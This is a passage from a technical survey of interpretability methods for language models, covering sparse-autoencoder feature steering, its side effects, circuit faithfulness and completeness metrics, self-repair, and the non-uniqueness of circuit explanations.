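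Gradients also helped in choosing features. In 28 comparisons across the four models, choosing the feature with the largest attribution found the one with the strongest steering effect 16 times, compared with 3 times for the statistical method and once for the probe. Liu and colleagues found related but weaker evidence. They kept the 50 features with the highest activation-based scores and replaced the next 50 with a random selection from ranks 51–150. Some of the 32 sets made this way steered better than the original 100 features, but a few might do so by luck.

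However, a gradient only describes small changes. At a strength scaled to the feature's natural maximum, the attribution still predicted the direction of the steering effect for nearly all features. At five times that strength, the size of the effect differed from the prediction by more than half for most features. Many published steering experiments use strengths in this range or above.

Even a complete ablation can be too large a step for gradient-based attribution to predict accurately, so experimenters still have to run large edits to learn their effects. An example in the paper's appendix illustrates this. Suppose the activation is a single number, 0 on half of the prompts and 2 on the rest, and the output is $x^2/4$. Ablation lowers the output from 1 to 0 on half of the prompts, an average fall of 0.5. The gradient at 2 is 1, so the attribution predicts a fall of 2 on those prompts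 and an average fall of 1, twice the true value. The probe correctly predicts 0.5. Guo and colleagues use the example to show why the two predictions differ, but they don't compare either with the full ablation.

Jørgensen and Hansen chose features mainly by their activity on tagged posts, and these features steered well. Dropping the output score from their selection made only a modest difference. These results are consistent with the theorem, which rules out a guarantee but not a useful correlation. Their task was also easier in one respect than that of Guo and colleagues, who tried to predict the size and direction of a specified edit's effect. Jørgensen and Hansen needed features that could introduce a topic at some strength, and they found that strength by testing.

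### Side effects

An edit that has the intended effect may also damage unrelated abilities. In 2024, O'Brien and colleagues used SAEs to steer refusal, a model's tendency to decline harmful requests. According to *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, this improved the targeted safety behaviour but degraded unrelated capabilities. The trade-off isn't always bad. *AxBench* cites a 2024 experiment in which Karvonen and colleagues used SAEs to stop a model from writing regular expressions in code, and no competing method was better on one measure without being worse on another.

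Two studies from 2026 try to predict how a feature will behave before anyone steers with it. *Pre-Intervention Prediction* measures two kinds of side effect for 300 features in each of four models. *Stability* is the average of

$$\big|\cos\big(\Delta\ell_i,\ \overline{\Delta\ell}\big)\big|$$

over contexts, where $\Delta\ell_i$ is the change in the model's next-token scores in context $i$ and $\overline{\Delta\ell}$ is the average change. It is 1 if the edit always pushes the scores along the same line. *Collateral spread* counts how many features in a later layer move by more than a small threshold, relative to the size of the effect on the output.

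The predictors include how crowded the decoder directions are, how often the feature is active, and which tokens it promotes directly. Together they predicted side effects better than the feature's frequency or strength alone, though only weakly in Gemma 2 2B. Among features not used to fit the method, those it predicted to be clean were better on both stability and collateral spread in GPT-2. They were reliably better only on stability in Pythia-70M, and only on collateral spread in Llama 3.1 8B. Gemma 2 2B showed a partial improvement in collateral spread. The most useful predictors also differed between models, so a developer would have to fit the method again for each model.

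These results come from editing a single unit at one token, so they may not apply to strong steering. Changes in other features are also only an indirect sign of lost ability.

In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) predict how much steering a feature needs. They measured the smallest steering strength that raised a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points on 100 safety-related prompts. Features whose decoder directions had many close neighbours needed less steering, presumably because adding such a feature also adds to its neighbours, which may promote refusal too.

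The size of this relationship varied across models and layers. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the rank correlation between crowding and the required strength was −0.55, or about 30% of the variance in the ranks. In the 2B model it was −0.29 at layer 20 and −0.51 at layer 22, and there was no relationship at layer 24. In Llama 3.1 8B, the strongest correlation for either measure of crowding was −0.27. The predictions separated easy-to-steer features from hard ones with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.82. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen easy feature ranks above a randomly chosen hard one, so 0.5 is chance. The same predictions explained almost none of the variation in the required strength, partly because the researchers tried only a few strengths. At layer 20 of the 2B model, 87 of the 88 features that reached the target did so at a strength of 2, 3 or 5.

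The measurement of refusal was also rough, because the keyword classifier caught only 57.5% of refusals. Khan and colleagues think the true relationship is therefore stronger than the one they report, which is plausible if the missed refusals are unrelated to crowding.

Together, the two studies suggest that the overlap that makes a crowded feature easy to steer may also cause side effects. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction*, crowding was the strongest predictor of side effects in GPT-2. Khan and colleagues didn't measure effects on other abilities, so nobody has yet tested whether the features that are easiest to steer towards refusal also do the most damage to those abilities.

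### Detecting an error without correcting it

The most discouraging result for practical use comes from medicine. *Interpretability without actionability* tested whether edits could correct a model that overlooks emergencies. Physicians had classified 144 of the study's 400 patient descriptions as hazardous. Qwen 2.5 7B recognised 65 of these hazards and missed 79. A linear probe on its activations separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982, so the activations seemed to contain the information needed to identify the hazards.

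The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and clamped the 20 features most associated with hazards to one or two times their average strength on correctly recognised cases. Neither setting corrected any of the 79 errors or disrupted any of the 65 correct answers, and clamping random features had the same result.

The SAE was probably too poor for this to be a fair test. The researchers trained it on 62,662 activations, all from the same 400 cases, or fewer than four for each of its 16,384 features. Even a short fine-tuning run for an ordinary SAE can use 25 million tokens. The features were also hardly sparse, with an average of 1,455 active on each token, compared with fewer than 300 in Templeton and colleagues' much larger SAEs. The edit changed only 20 of the 3,695 features that were significantly associated with hazards.

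The SAE edit changed none of the 144 answers in any condition, which is also suspicious. In another part of the study, adding a random direction to the activations corrected 7 of the 79 errors, presumably by changing borderline answers. The SAE edit therefore seems to have had almost no influence on the model, and a fault in the implementation could explain that as easily as a limit of the method.

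The other methods do better but still leave most errors in place. One of them takes the difference between average activations on recognised and missed hazards and adds it at a late layer. At a strength of 10, this corrected 19 of the 79 errors and disrupted 4 of the 65 correct answers. At a strength of 1, it corrected 5 and disrupted 5. This is a fairer test of whether the model can use the information, and it suggests that steering can correct some of the errors.

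The probe's accuracy may also overstate how much information about hazards the model encodes. Physicians wrote half of the cases, and the other half were real patient messages. Of the 144 hazards, 132 were in the physician-written half, while 188 of the 256 benign cases were real messages. A probe that only detected which half a case came from would have an AUROC of about 0.83. Some of the 3,695 "hazard" features could likewise be responding to the style of the text, in which case there would be no reason to expect that strengthening them would make the model advise calling an ambulance.

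## Why does a causal effect not reveal the circuit that produces a behaviour?

Even if an edit keeps the activation ordinary and changes the behaviour exactly as predicted, the researcher does not know how the model produces the behaviour without the edit.

### From a correlation to a complete circuit

Researchers make claims of very different strength about features, and each needs its own kind of experiment. The table lists the claims from weakest to strongest.

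| Claim | Experiment that supports it |
|---|---|
| The feature correlates with the behaviour | Record its strength on prompts with and without the behaviour |
| Changing the feature changes the behaviour | Steer, clamp or ablate it |
| The feature is sufficient or necessary in some contexts | Switch it on where the behaviour is absent, or remove it where the behaviour is present |
| The feature carries the effect on ordinary inputs | Patch in its strength from a matched prompt, and compare the result with the effect of changing the prompt |
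| Its causes and consequences are known | Change earlier components and record the feature, then change the feature while holding later components fixed |
| Nothing else contributes | Ablate everything outside the proposed circuit, then ablate the circuit itself, alone and together with other components |

Steering alone shows that changing a feature changes the behaviour. It can also show that the feature is sufficient for the behaviour, but only in the contexts and at the strength tested. Showing that the feature is necessary requires ablating it, and stronger claims require experiments on other components as well.

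The order is only rough. For example, a feature with the same strength on every prompt correlates with nothing, but the model may still fail without it.

A feature can affect a behaviour without producing most of it on ordinary inputs. Suppose that changing "The teacher" to "The teachers" raises the log probability of "are" relative to "is" by 5 nats, and that copying only the strength of one plural-subject feature from the second prompt to the first raises it by 1. The feature's natural change then accounts for about a fifth of the difference on its own. A researcher could probably get the full 5 nats by steering the feature harder, but that would not mean the feature normally produces the whole difference.

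### Direct and mediated effects

In two hypothetical models, an input $x$ sets feature A, and A sets feature B, so $A = x$ and $B = A$. In the first model, A acts directly on the output $Y$, and $Y = 2A$. In the second, A acts on the output only through B, and $Y = 2B$.

Adding 1 to A raises the output by 2 in both models. Recording B does not distinguish them, because B rises by 1 in both. To tell them apart, the researcher has to keep the edit to A and return B to its original value. The output then still rises by 2 in the model with the direct route, but does not rise in the other.

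If both routes exist, with $B = aA$ and $Y = cA + bB$, adding 1 to A changes the output by

$$c + ab .$$

If A affects the output both directly and through B, the direct effect is $c$ and the effect through B is $ab$, where $a$ is the effect of A on B and $b$ is the effect of B on the output. Steering A measures only the sum, $c + ab$. When $c = 2$, $a = 1$ and $b = -2$, the two effects cancel and steering A doesn't change the output.

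In a nonlinear model, A's direct effect and its effect through B may not add up to its total effect. Suppose $B = A$ and $Y = A \times B$. Raising A from 1 to 2 also raises B to 2, so Y rises from 1 to 4, an increase of 3. Raising A to 2 while holding B at 1 increases Y by only 1, and so does raising B to 2 while holding A at 1. The remaining 1 comes from the two changes acting together, so it belongs to neither route.

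In a transformer, the vector that an edit adds to the residual stream stays there unless later layers cancel it, so it can affect the output directly. It also changes what the later layers compute. To separate these effects, a researcher records the later features in an unedited run and holds them at those values during the edited run. This can put the model in an unnatural state, because the edited feature has changed but the later features that depend on it have not. There are also many possible routes to test, since even 20 candidate intermediate features give over a million sets that a researcher could hold fixed.

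### Either-or circuits

Now suppose A and B are both active, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is. Ablating either one leaves the output at 1. Someone who ablates one feature at a time would conclude that neither matters, although either alone would produce the output.

The result depends on how the output combines its inputs, and on whether the researcher removes a feature or switches it on:

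| Rule | Both active, then A removed | Neither active, then A switched on |
|---|---|---|
| OR: either is enough | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| AND: both are needed | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Addition: $Y = A + B$ | 2 → 1 | 0 → 1 |

If either of two features is enough to produce a behaviour (an OR), ablating one has no effect because the other still produces it. If both are needed (an AND), steering one has no effect while the other is inactive. A feature that does nothing when steered may therefore still be essential on ordinary inputs, where its partner is active too.

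A backup component also makes ablation misleading. Suppose B switches on only when A is missing. Ablating A then leaves the output unchanged, as in the either-or circuit, even though A alone produced the output in the original run. To tell the two circuits apart, the researcher has to check whether B was active before the ablation.

### Backup components and self-repair

Wang and colleagues found such backups in GPT-2 Small in 2022. When they ablated the attention heads that copy the correct name in sentences like the one about Mary and John, other heads that had been largely inactive took over and restored much of the performance.

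*The Hydra Effect* reported something similar for the recall of facts in 2023. When the researchers ablated one attention layer, the effect of another layer increased. A ranking of components by the effect of ablating them therefore partly reflects how the damaged network compensates. The result was also puzzling, because such ablations never happen in ordinary use, so parameters that protect against them would seem to be wasted.

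The early experiments used narrow sets of prompts. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual attention heads in several model families and sizes, using the full range of text that models train on. They again found self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between prompts. On some prompts, later components overcorrected, so removing a head had the opposite of its expected effect.

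Part of the explanation is that a transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size before computing its predictions. If an ablation shortens the stream, this step magnifies whatever is left, even without any backup. Suppose the stream consists of two perpendicular parts of lengths 3 and 4. Its length is 5, so rescaling it to length 1 gives parts of 0.6 and 0.8. If an ablation removes the first part, the length falls to 4, and rescaling makes the second part 1.0 instead of 0.8. If both parts favour the same answer equally per unit of length, the rescaling restores 0.2 of the 0.6 lost, or a third.

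Rushing and Nanda also found small sets of neurons that counteract the ablation. They speculate about whether each layer refines a running guess at the answer. If so, later layers would correct errors from any source, and self-repair would be less wasteful than it first seemed.

These experiments show that a small ablation effect is weak evidence that a component is unimportant. However, they removed heads and layers, so they do not show how much a model compensates when someone ablates a single SAE feature.

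### Logic gates in GPT-2

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looked for AND, OR and additive connections in GPT-2 Small and compared two ways of patching. *Noising* runs the model on the original prompt and replaces a component's value with the one it has on an altered prompt. *Denoising* runs the model on the altered prompt and restores the component's original value. As in the table above, noising finds all the inputs to an AND gate but can miss those of an OR gate, while denoising does the reverse. Both find additive connections.

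They therefore ran both searches and classified connections found only by noising as AND, connections found only by denoising as OR, and the rest as additive. On the task with names, they then removed one or two connections into the same component and measured the change in KL divergence. For AND gates, removing one connection changed the divergence about as much as removing two. For OR gates, removing one changed it little. For additive gates, removing two changed it much more than removing one.

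The OR result partly follows from the method, since noising tends to miss a connection when removing it alone has little effect. The functions of the connected components are more informative. Inputs to OR gates almost always came from components that earlier work had assigned the same function, as expected of interchangeable routes, while inputs to AND gates typically came from components with different functions.

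The experiments do not show how common each type of gate is. One search method found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and additive connections, while another found many more additive ones. Also, if one of the two searches used for the classification returns many more connections than the other, some additive connections are mislabelled as AND or OR.

OR gates also help explain why repeated searches return different circuits. A search for the smallest circuit that reproduces the behaviour needs only one input from each OR gate, and any of them will do. Ten OR gates with two inputs each would allow $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ equally good circuits. Chen, Yang and colleagues ran searches from 30 random starting points, compared the resulting circuits in pairs, and counted the connections that appeared in only one circuit of each pair. For one method, with circuits of 1,000 connections on the task with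 names, combining noising and denoising reduced this count by about 90 on average.

### Several explanations that pass the same tests

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked whether a strict enough test would leave only one explanation, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

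They first listed every subnetwork and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly with everything else removed. For each of these circuits, they then looked for ways to interpret the units as logic gates that were consistent with the units' activations, and found 536 on average.

For example, suppose a single unit computes $a + b$ from inputs that are 0 or 1, so its value is 0, 1 or 2. The unit computes OR if we count values above 0.5 as "true", and AND if we count only values above 1.5 as "true". Its activations are compatible with both descriptions.

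The count of 85 circuits may exaggerate the problem. Some may differ only by a redundant connection, because the researchers did not require the circuits to be minimal. The researchers also relied on recorded activations to search for interpretations, and intervening on the units might have ruled out many of those interpretations.

The second half of the experiment did use interventions. The researchers started from two candidate algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of units that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate variables. They changed a variable in an algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked that the outputs agreed. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, in a total of 159 different placements in the network.

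Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number rose from 8 to 3,700 when the researchers started from algorithms, and from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, presumably because the network had less spare capacity, but the reduction levelled off at about four gates.

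These results were obtained with tiny networks, Boolean variables and particular criteria for a valid explanation. A language model performs a huge number of tasks with the same weights, so it may have less spare capacity for each one. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might not occur in larger models, but argue that anyone who thinks it disappears at scale should show why.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, offer some evidence that largely different circuits in GPT-2 can produce the same behaviour. They searched for a circuit that could choose the correct name over the wrong one while every other connection was set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections out of about 32,500, and shared only 96. Each chose the correct name every time. Further searches produced 20 such circuits,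 with fewer and fewer connections common to all of them.

The paper's results cast doubt on its conclusion that the circuits coexist in the normally operating model and are not backups that ablation triggers. When the researchers removed only the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, about the same as guessing between two names, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections were still in place. Either the 96 shared connections are essential, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is inactive. Either way, the second circuit does not simply take over when the first is removed.

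Setting tens of thousands of connections to zero also puts the model in a highly unnatural state. With so many possible subnetworks, an optimiser may find some that can do the task on their own but normally play little part in it. The experiment is good evidence that passing this test does not identify a unique circuit, but much weaker evidence that GPT-2 has 20 separate mechanisms for choosing a name.

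### Can any algorithm be fitted to any network?

In the XOR network, the researchers matched variables to groups of units. Distributed alignment search is more flexible because it first transforms the activation and then looks for the variables in the new coordinates. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if this transformation, which they call an alignment map, can be any invertible function.

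The researcher applies the map $\phi$ to the activation $h$ on one input, replaces the coordinates assigned to a variable with those from another input, applies $\phi^{-1}$, and runs the rest of the network. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of these swaps after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.

Sutter and colleagues prove that for any algorithm and any network, some map gives perfect accuracy, provided that:

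- the possible inputs can be listed, as text strings can
- different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer
- at every layer, some activation leads to each possible output
- the network has enough layers and units to match the order of the algorithm's steps
- the network solves the task.

Roughly, swapping coordinates creates a combination that no input produces. The network's ordinary behaviour doesn't determine where $\phi^{-1}$ should send that combination, so the map can send it to an activation that gives the required answer. In that case, the map carries out the algorithm and the network only reads out the result.

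The experiments suggest that this can also happen in practice. The researchers used the task with names and an algorithm with one internal variable, which records the order of the names. With a sufficiently complex map, Pythia language models with random weights reached 100% accuracy under interventions, although they could not do the task. However, on a different task in a small network, even the complex maps never got above chance for an algorithm that just copies one of its inputs.

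The main reply is to restrict which maps are allowed. A linear map cannot store an answer for every combination, and in the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested (410 million parameters), the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own ability during training. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives a philosophical reason for this restriction. Hilary Putnam and John Searle had long ago argued that loose definitions let almost any physical system count as running almost any program, so the paper argues that a claim that a network implements an algorithm is meaningful only relative to a permitted class of maps. It defends linear maps as a reasonable choice in many cases, because later parts of a network can easily read linearly encoded information.

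The same work discusses three conditions for saying that part of a system represents something. A plural-subject feature meets them if it carries information about whether the subject is plural, the model uses this information to choose the verb, and the feature can be wrong. One way to check the last condition is to look at unedited runs in which the model writes "The teachers is". In those runs, the feature should often be inactive, as if the subject were singular.

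*Parasite Features* (2026) reports that even linear maps can combine causally unrelated features into something that imitates the hypothesised variable. A more flexible map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. The paper still recommends flexible maps when simple ones fail, because the model may represent the variable nonlinearly.

Another option is to test the map on new cases, which is a good way to expose a map that has memorised its answers. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on some names and tested it on others, its accuracy was low. But this test would not settle every dispute, because the contested direction that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2 worked on new names and sentence templates.

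*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that even perfect agreement under interventions does not establish where in the network each variable is represented. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that there is generally more than one way to map between a given network and a given algorithm.

The theorem does not apply directly to SAE edits, because they add a vector without searching for a map that makes the intervention succeed. But SAEs have their own problem with uniqueness.

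### Different features from the same activations

The features an SAE learns depend on the random weights it starts from. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs that differed only in these starting weights. They paired the features of two SAEs as closely as possible, and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between the two features' encoder weights and between their decoder directions. By this standard, two SAEs for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, and two larger ones for Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

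Some of the unshared features are meaningful. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict fairly well when the feature was active. The closest match in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments of words. Even when nine SAEs were compared, about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in any of the others.

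Ablating an SAE feature removes whatever the dictionary has grouped together. Suppose the activation is $(h_1, h_2) = (1, 1)$ and the output is $h_1 + h_2 = 2$. One SAE might describe the activation with two features, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and ablating either would halve the output. Another might use a single feature along $(1, 1)$, and ablating it would reduce the output to zero. Both reconstructions are exact and both ablation results are correct, but whether we conclude that two features contribute equally or that one feature is responsible depends on the dictionary. The effect of adding a particular vector to a particular activation is still a fact about the language model, whichever SAE supplied the vector.

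How much SAEs disagree depends on their design and training. Older SAEs that penalise total feature strength were more consistent than those that keep a fixed number of the strongest features. Earlier studies of smaller SAEs had found that over 90% of features recurred. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement fell with dictionary size and rose with longer training.

Some of the disagreement between SAEs may come from stopping training too early. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer that does modular arithmetic. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, when the decoder directions of different SAEs were still no more alike than random ones. Their similarity kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at an average cosine of 0.73, which is 2.44 times the value for random directions. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder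 Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports the same delay. It also reports that SAEs converge more slowly on when features are active than on the features' directions.

It is unclear how much this remedy would help with the SAEs used on large models. The Pythia SAEs that shared only 42% of their features had already trained on 8 billion tokens. As a precaution, researchers can repeat an important experiment with a second SAE and report whether it leads to the same conclusion. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's features as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a list of the features the model uses.

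### When a reliable effect is enough

For many purposes, an explanation doesn't have to be unique. Méloux and colleagues describe the pragmatic view that an explanation is good if it helps people predict or control the system. They note that Wu and colleagues defended distributed alignment search partly on these grounds in the dispute over the subspace-patching illusion. The methods also pass tests that many alternatives would fail, and one of several circuits can still be a real part of how the model works.

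A monitor that flags dangerous requests needs a feature that correlates with danger on the inputs it will encounter, but the feature does not have to cause anything. A developer who only wants to control the model's behaviour can judge an edit by the model's answers, as with activation capping. If two SAEs provide different features that work equally well, the developer can use either.

The circuit's structure matters when conditions change. Suppose a developer ablates a feature and the model no longer gives harmful instructions on any test prompt. If another route to the same output is inactive on those prompts, the behaviour can return in deployment. Self-repair can cause a similar problem if later layers compensate for the ablation more strongly on some inputs than on others. More varied tests reduce this risk without requiring a full explanation of the circuit, but they can miss a route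 that only rare inputs activate.

Safety researchers sometimes want to make a much stronger claim, such as that a model will never lie. Paulo and Belrose cite the hope that a complete list of a model's features would let us verify this. No number of successful edits to a "deception" feature would justify the claim, because another part of the model might still produce lies.

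## How much of a behaviour do circuits built from features account for?

A successful edit to a feature doesn't show how much of the behaviour comes from elsewhere in the model. Researchers can measure this for a proposed circuit with two ablations. Ablating everything outside the circuit shows how much of the behaviour the circuit produces alone, and ablating the circuit shows how much the rest of the model produces.

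### Faithfulness and completeness

Let $m$ be a measure of the behaviour, such as the log probability of the right verb minus that of the wrong one, averaged over many sentences. Write $m(M)$ for its value in the full model $M$, $m(C)$ for its value when everything outside the circuit $C$ is ablated, and $m(\varnothing)$ for its value when every component is ablated. Marks and colleagues define the *faithfulness* of the circuit as

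$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)} .$$

Subtracting $m(\varnothing)$ excludes from the circuit's score any performance that remains when everything is ablated. For example, if the ablation sets components to their averages, the model may still have the information that a verb comes next, but none about the particular sentence.

Suppose the measure is 3.0 in the full model, 0.2 with everything ablated and 2.3 with only the circuit intact. Then

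$$F(C) = \frac{2.3 - 0.2}{3.0 - 0.2} = \frac{2.1}{2.8} = 0.75 .$$

To test *completeness*, Marks and colleagues ablate the circuit and apply the same formula to the rest of the model. The ideal score is 0. If the measure is 0.9 after the ablation, the score is $(0.9 - 0.2)/2.8 = 0.25$. A quarter of the behaviour remains, so something outside the circuit contributes to it.

In this example the two scores add up to 1, as they would if every component contributed separately, but they don't always. If the circuit and the rest of the model can each produce the behaviour alone, both scores are 1, and the circuit is perfectly faithful but badly incomplete. If the behaviour needs both, both scores are 0. A score above 1 is also a warning sign, because it means the circuit omits components that normally suppress the behaviour.

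### Scores depend on the ablation

The most studied circuit in a language model is one Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small for sentences about two people, such as Mary and John. When they ablated everything outside this circuit, the model kept 87% of its preference for the correct name. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders recalculated this score in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* and found that it depended heavily on details of the test.

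Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections at particular token positions, but they tested it by ablating whole components. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the score rose substantially. At the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median was well over 100%, which is a problem because this test matches the original hypothesis best. Ablating at every token position lowered the score. Replacing activations with values from another prompt instead of an average also lowered it, though the difference was statistically clear only for whole components. Under some combinations of these choices, the score fell below 0%, which means that the circuit alone gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one.

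The score also depends on how it is averaged across prompts. Suppose the full model's preference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1.5. Dividing the averages gives $2.25/2.5 = 90\%$, while averaging the two percentages, 75% and 150%, gives 112.5%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, and Miller and colleagues got much higher scores by averaging the percentages. They also found that scores varied widely between prompts. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent, which can happen when the full model's preference is close to zero. A circuit with a good average may therefore match the full model poorly on many individual prompts.

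There may be no single correct way to ablate part of a model. In one example, researchers compiled the weights of a tiny transformer from a written program that outputs, at each position, the share of earlier characters that are the letter x. One connection in the model carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input of a given length. Setting this connection to zero destroys that information, which suggests that the connection belongs in the circuit. But if it is instead replaced with its value on another input of the same length, nothing changes, and the circuit can leave it out. Whether the circuit should include the connection depends on whether working out the position is part of the task.

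Earlier researchers tested three automatic search methods against the zero-ablation circuit, even though the methods searched by replacing values with those from other inputs. All three seemed to fail. Miller and colleagues adapted two of them to work on connections, then compared all three with the correct circuit for that kind of replacement. Every method recovered it perfectly.

A benchmark can make circuits comparable by fixing the ablation in advance and including models whose algorithm is known. The seven circuit studies that Miller and colleagues surveyed had no such standard, and no two used the same procedure. Even with a fixed procedure, a circuit's score depends on the ablation and prompts chosen, so a score of 75% might not hold under others.

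### Circuits made of features and errors

Each attention head and feed-forward layer does many unrelated jobs, so a faithful circuit made of them can still be hard to understand. Marks and colleagues therefore build circuits from SAE features and include the reconstruction error at each place in the model as a node. The features and errors add up to the original activation, so the full graph computes exactly what the model, Pythia-70M, computes.

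There are far too many nodes to patch one at a time, so they estimate the effects with gradients. If $a$ is a feature's strength on the sentence being run and $a_{\text{patch}}$ is its strength on the matched sentence, the estimated effect of patching it is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}} = \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,\big(a_{\text{patch}} - a\big).$$

If the measure rises by 0.5 for each unit of the feature, and patching would raise the feature by 4, the estimated effect is 2. Two runs of the model and one backward pass give estimates for every node at once. These estimates were too small in the earliest layers, so the researchers used gradients from ten points between the two values, which was slower but more accurate.

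They score the connection from a feature $u$ to a later feature $d$ in a similar way:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,\big(u_{\text{patch}} - u\big).$$

Suppose patching raises $u$ by 2, each unit of $u$ raises $d$ by 0.5, and each unit of $d$ raises the measure by 3. The connection from $u$ to $d$ then scores $3 \times 0.5 \times 2 = 3$. For features in the residual stream of consecutive layers, part of the influence passes through the attention and feed-forward nodes in between, which have connections of their own. If 0.3 of the 0.5 passes through those nodes, the method subtracts it and gives the direct connection a score of $3 \times 0.2 \times 2 = 1.2$. Finally, the researchers discard nodes and connections whose scores fall below chosen thresholds, so lower thresholds give larger circuits.

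"Sparse Feature Circuits" tested circuits on four kinds of sentence in which a verb must agree with its subject. On average, feature circuits with fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the behaviour, whereas circuits built from the model's own neurons needed about 1,500 nodes to account for half. Human raters also found the features easier to understand, giving those involved in agreement an average interpretability score of 62.3 out of 100, compared with 30.2 for neurons.

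The circuit explained in detail does much worse. It covers sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like…" and was kept small enough to label every feature by hand, with 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21. About four fifths of the behaviour disappears when the model runs with only these nodes, although the account described earlier, in which features for the subject's number and the start of the intervening clause lead to features for the verb form, is plausible. Components in the earliest layers mostly respond to specific words, and the test sentences use different words, so all the scores start from layer 2 and don't test the circuits' account of the layers before it.

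The circuits looked much better on completeness. Ablating only a few nodes from a feature circuit removed the model's ability to do the task, even with all the errors left in place, whereas it took hundreds of neurons to get the same result. This is good evidence that those features are necessary on these sentences, but weaker evidence that the circuit includes everything that matters. If every route through the model depends on detecting whether the subject is singular or plural, ablating the features that detect this will destroy the behaviour even if the circuit is missing the later steps.

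### Removing the error nodes

An error node in a circuit shows where the model holds relevant information, but not what that information is. Marks and colleagues measured how much their circuits rely on these nodes by removing them. The circuits did somewhat worse when they removed the errors of the attention and feed-forward outputs. Performance collapsed when they removed the errors of the residual stream, and adding more features could not fully restore it.

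The reconstruction errors of their SAEs may explain this. Inserting a single reconstruction raised Pythia-70M's loss by 0.01–0.05 nats for an attention output, 0.06–0.15 for a feed-forward output, and 0.24–0.58 for the residual stream. A circuit without residual-stream errors also has to pass through such a reconstruction at every layer. As shown earlier, much of the error is a linear function of the activation and may consist of features that the SAE missed, so better SAEs should reduce the problem. Marks and colleagues noticed that errors accounted for less of the total effect in circuits built with better SAEs.

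The comparison with neurons is therefore less favourable to features than the node counts suggest. An error node can hold as many numbers as the whole activation, while a neuron holds one. The neuron circuits also have no error nodes, so none of their effect goes unexplained in this sense.

An incomplete circuit can still be useful. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using biographies in which gender perfectly predicted profession. They then ablated the features in its circuit that a person judged irrelevant to the job, many of which responded to pronouns and names. On balanced data, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and from 24.4% to 76.0% for the group on which the classifier did worst. The circuit only had to contain the main features responsible for the bias.

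### Circuit tracing

An SAE describes the activation at one place in the model but not the computation between places. The feed-forward layers are the main obstacle to tracing that computation, because each one passes its input through thousands of neurons, and a single SAE feature may influence nearly all of them. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored *transcoders* as a way around this. A transcoder takes the input of a feed-forward layer and predicts its output using a wider layer in which few units are active, so it replaces the layer's computation, whereas an SAE only reconstructs the layer's output.

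Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed this into a method for explaining why a model chose a particular token. Their *cross-layer transcoder* has features that read the residual stream $x^{\ell}$ at one layer $\ell$ but can contribute to the output of that feed-forward layer and all later ones:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'} .$$

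Here $a^{\ell}$ is the list of feature strengths at layer $\ell$, $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the predicted output of its feed-forward layer, and the matrices $W$ are learned weights. JumpReLU sets values below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The researchers trained transcoders with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models.

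Replacing the output of every feed-forward layer with these predictions gives a *replacement model*. With the largest transcoder, the replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same most likely token as the original on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were harder than average, because the researchers kept only those on which the original was right but less than 80% confident. The replacement's errors build up because each transcoder reads activations that earlier replacements have altered, and these activations can be unlike anything in the transcoder's training data.

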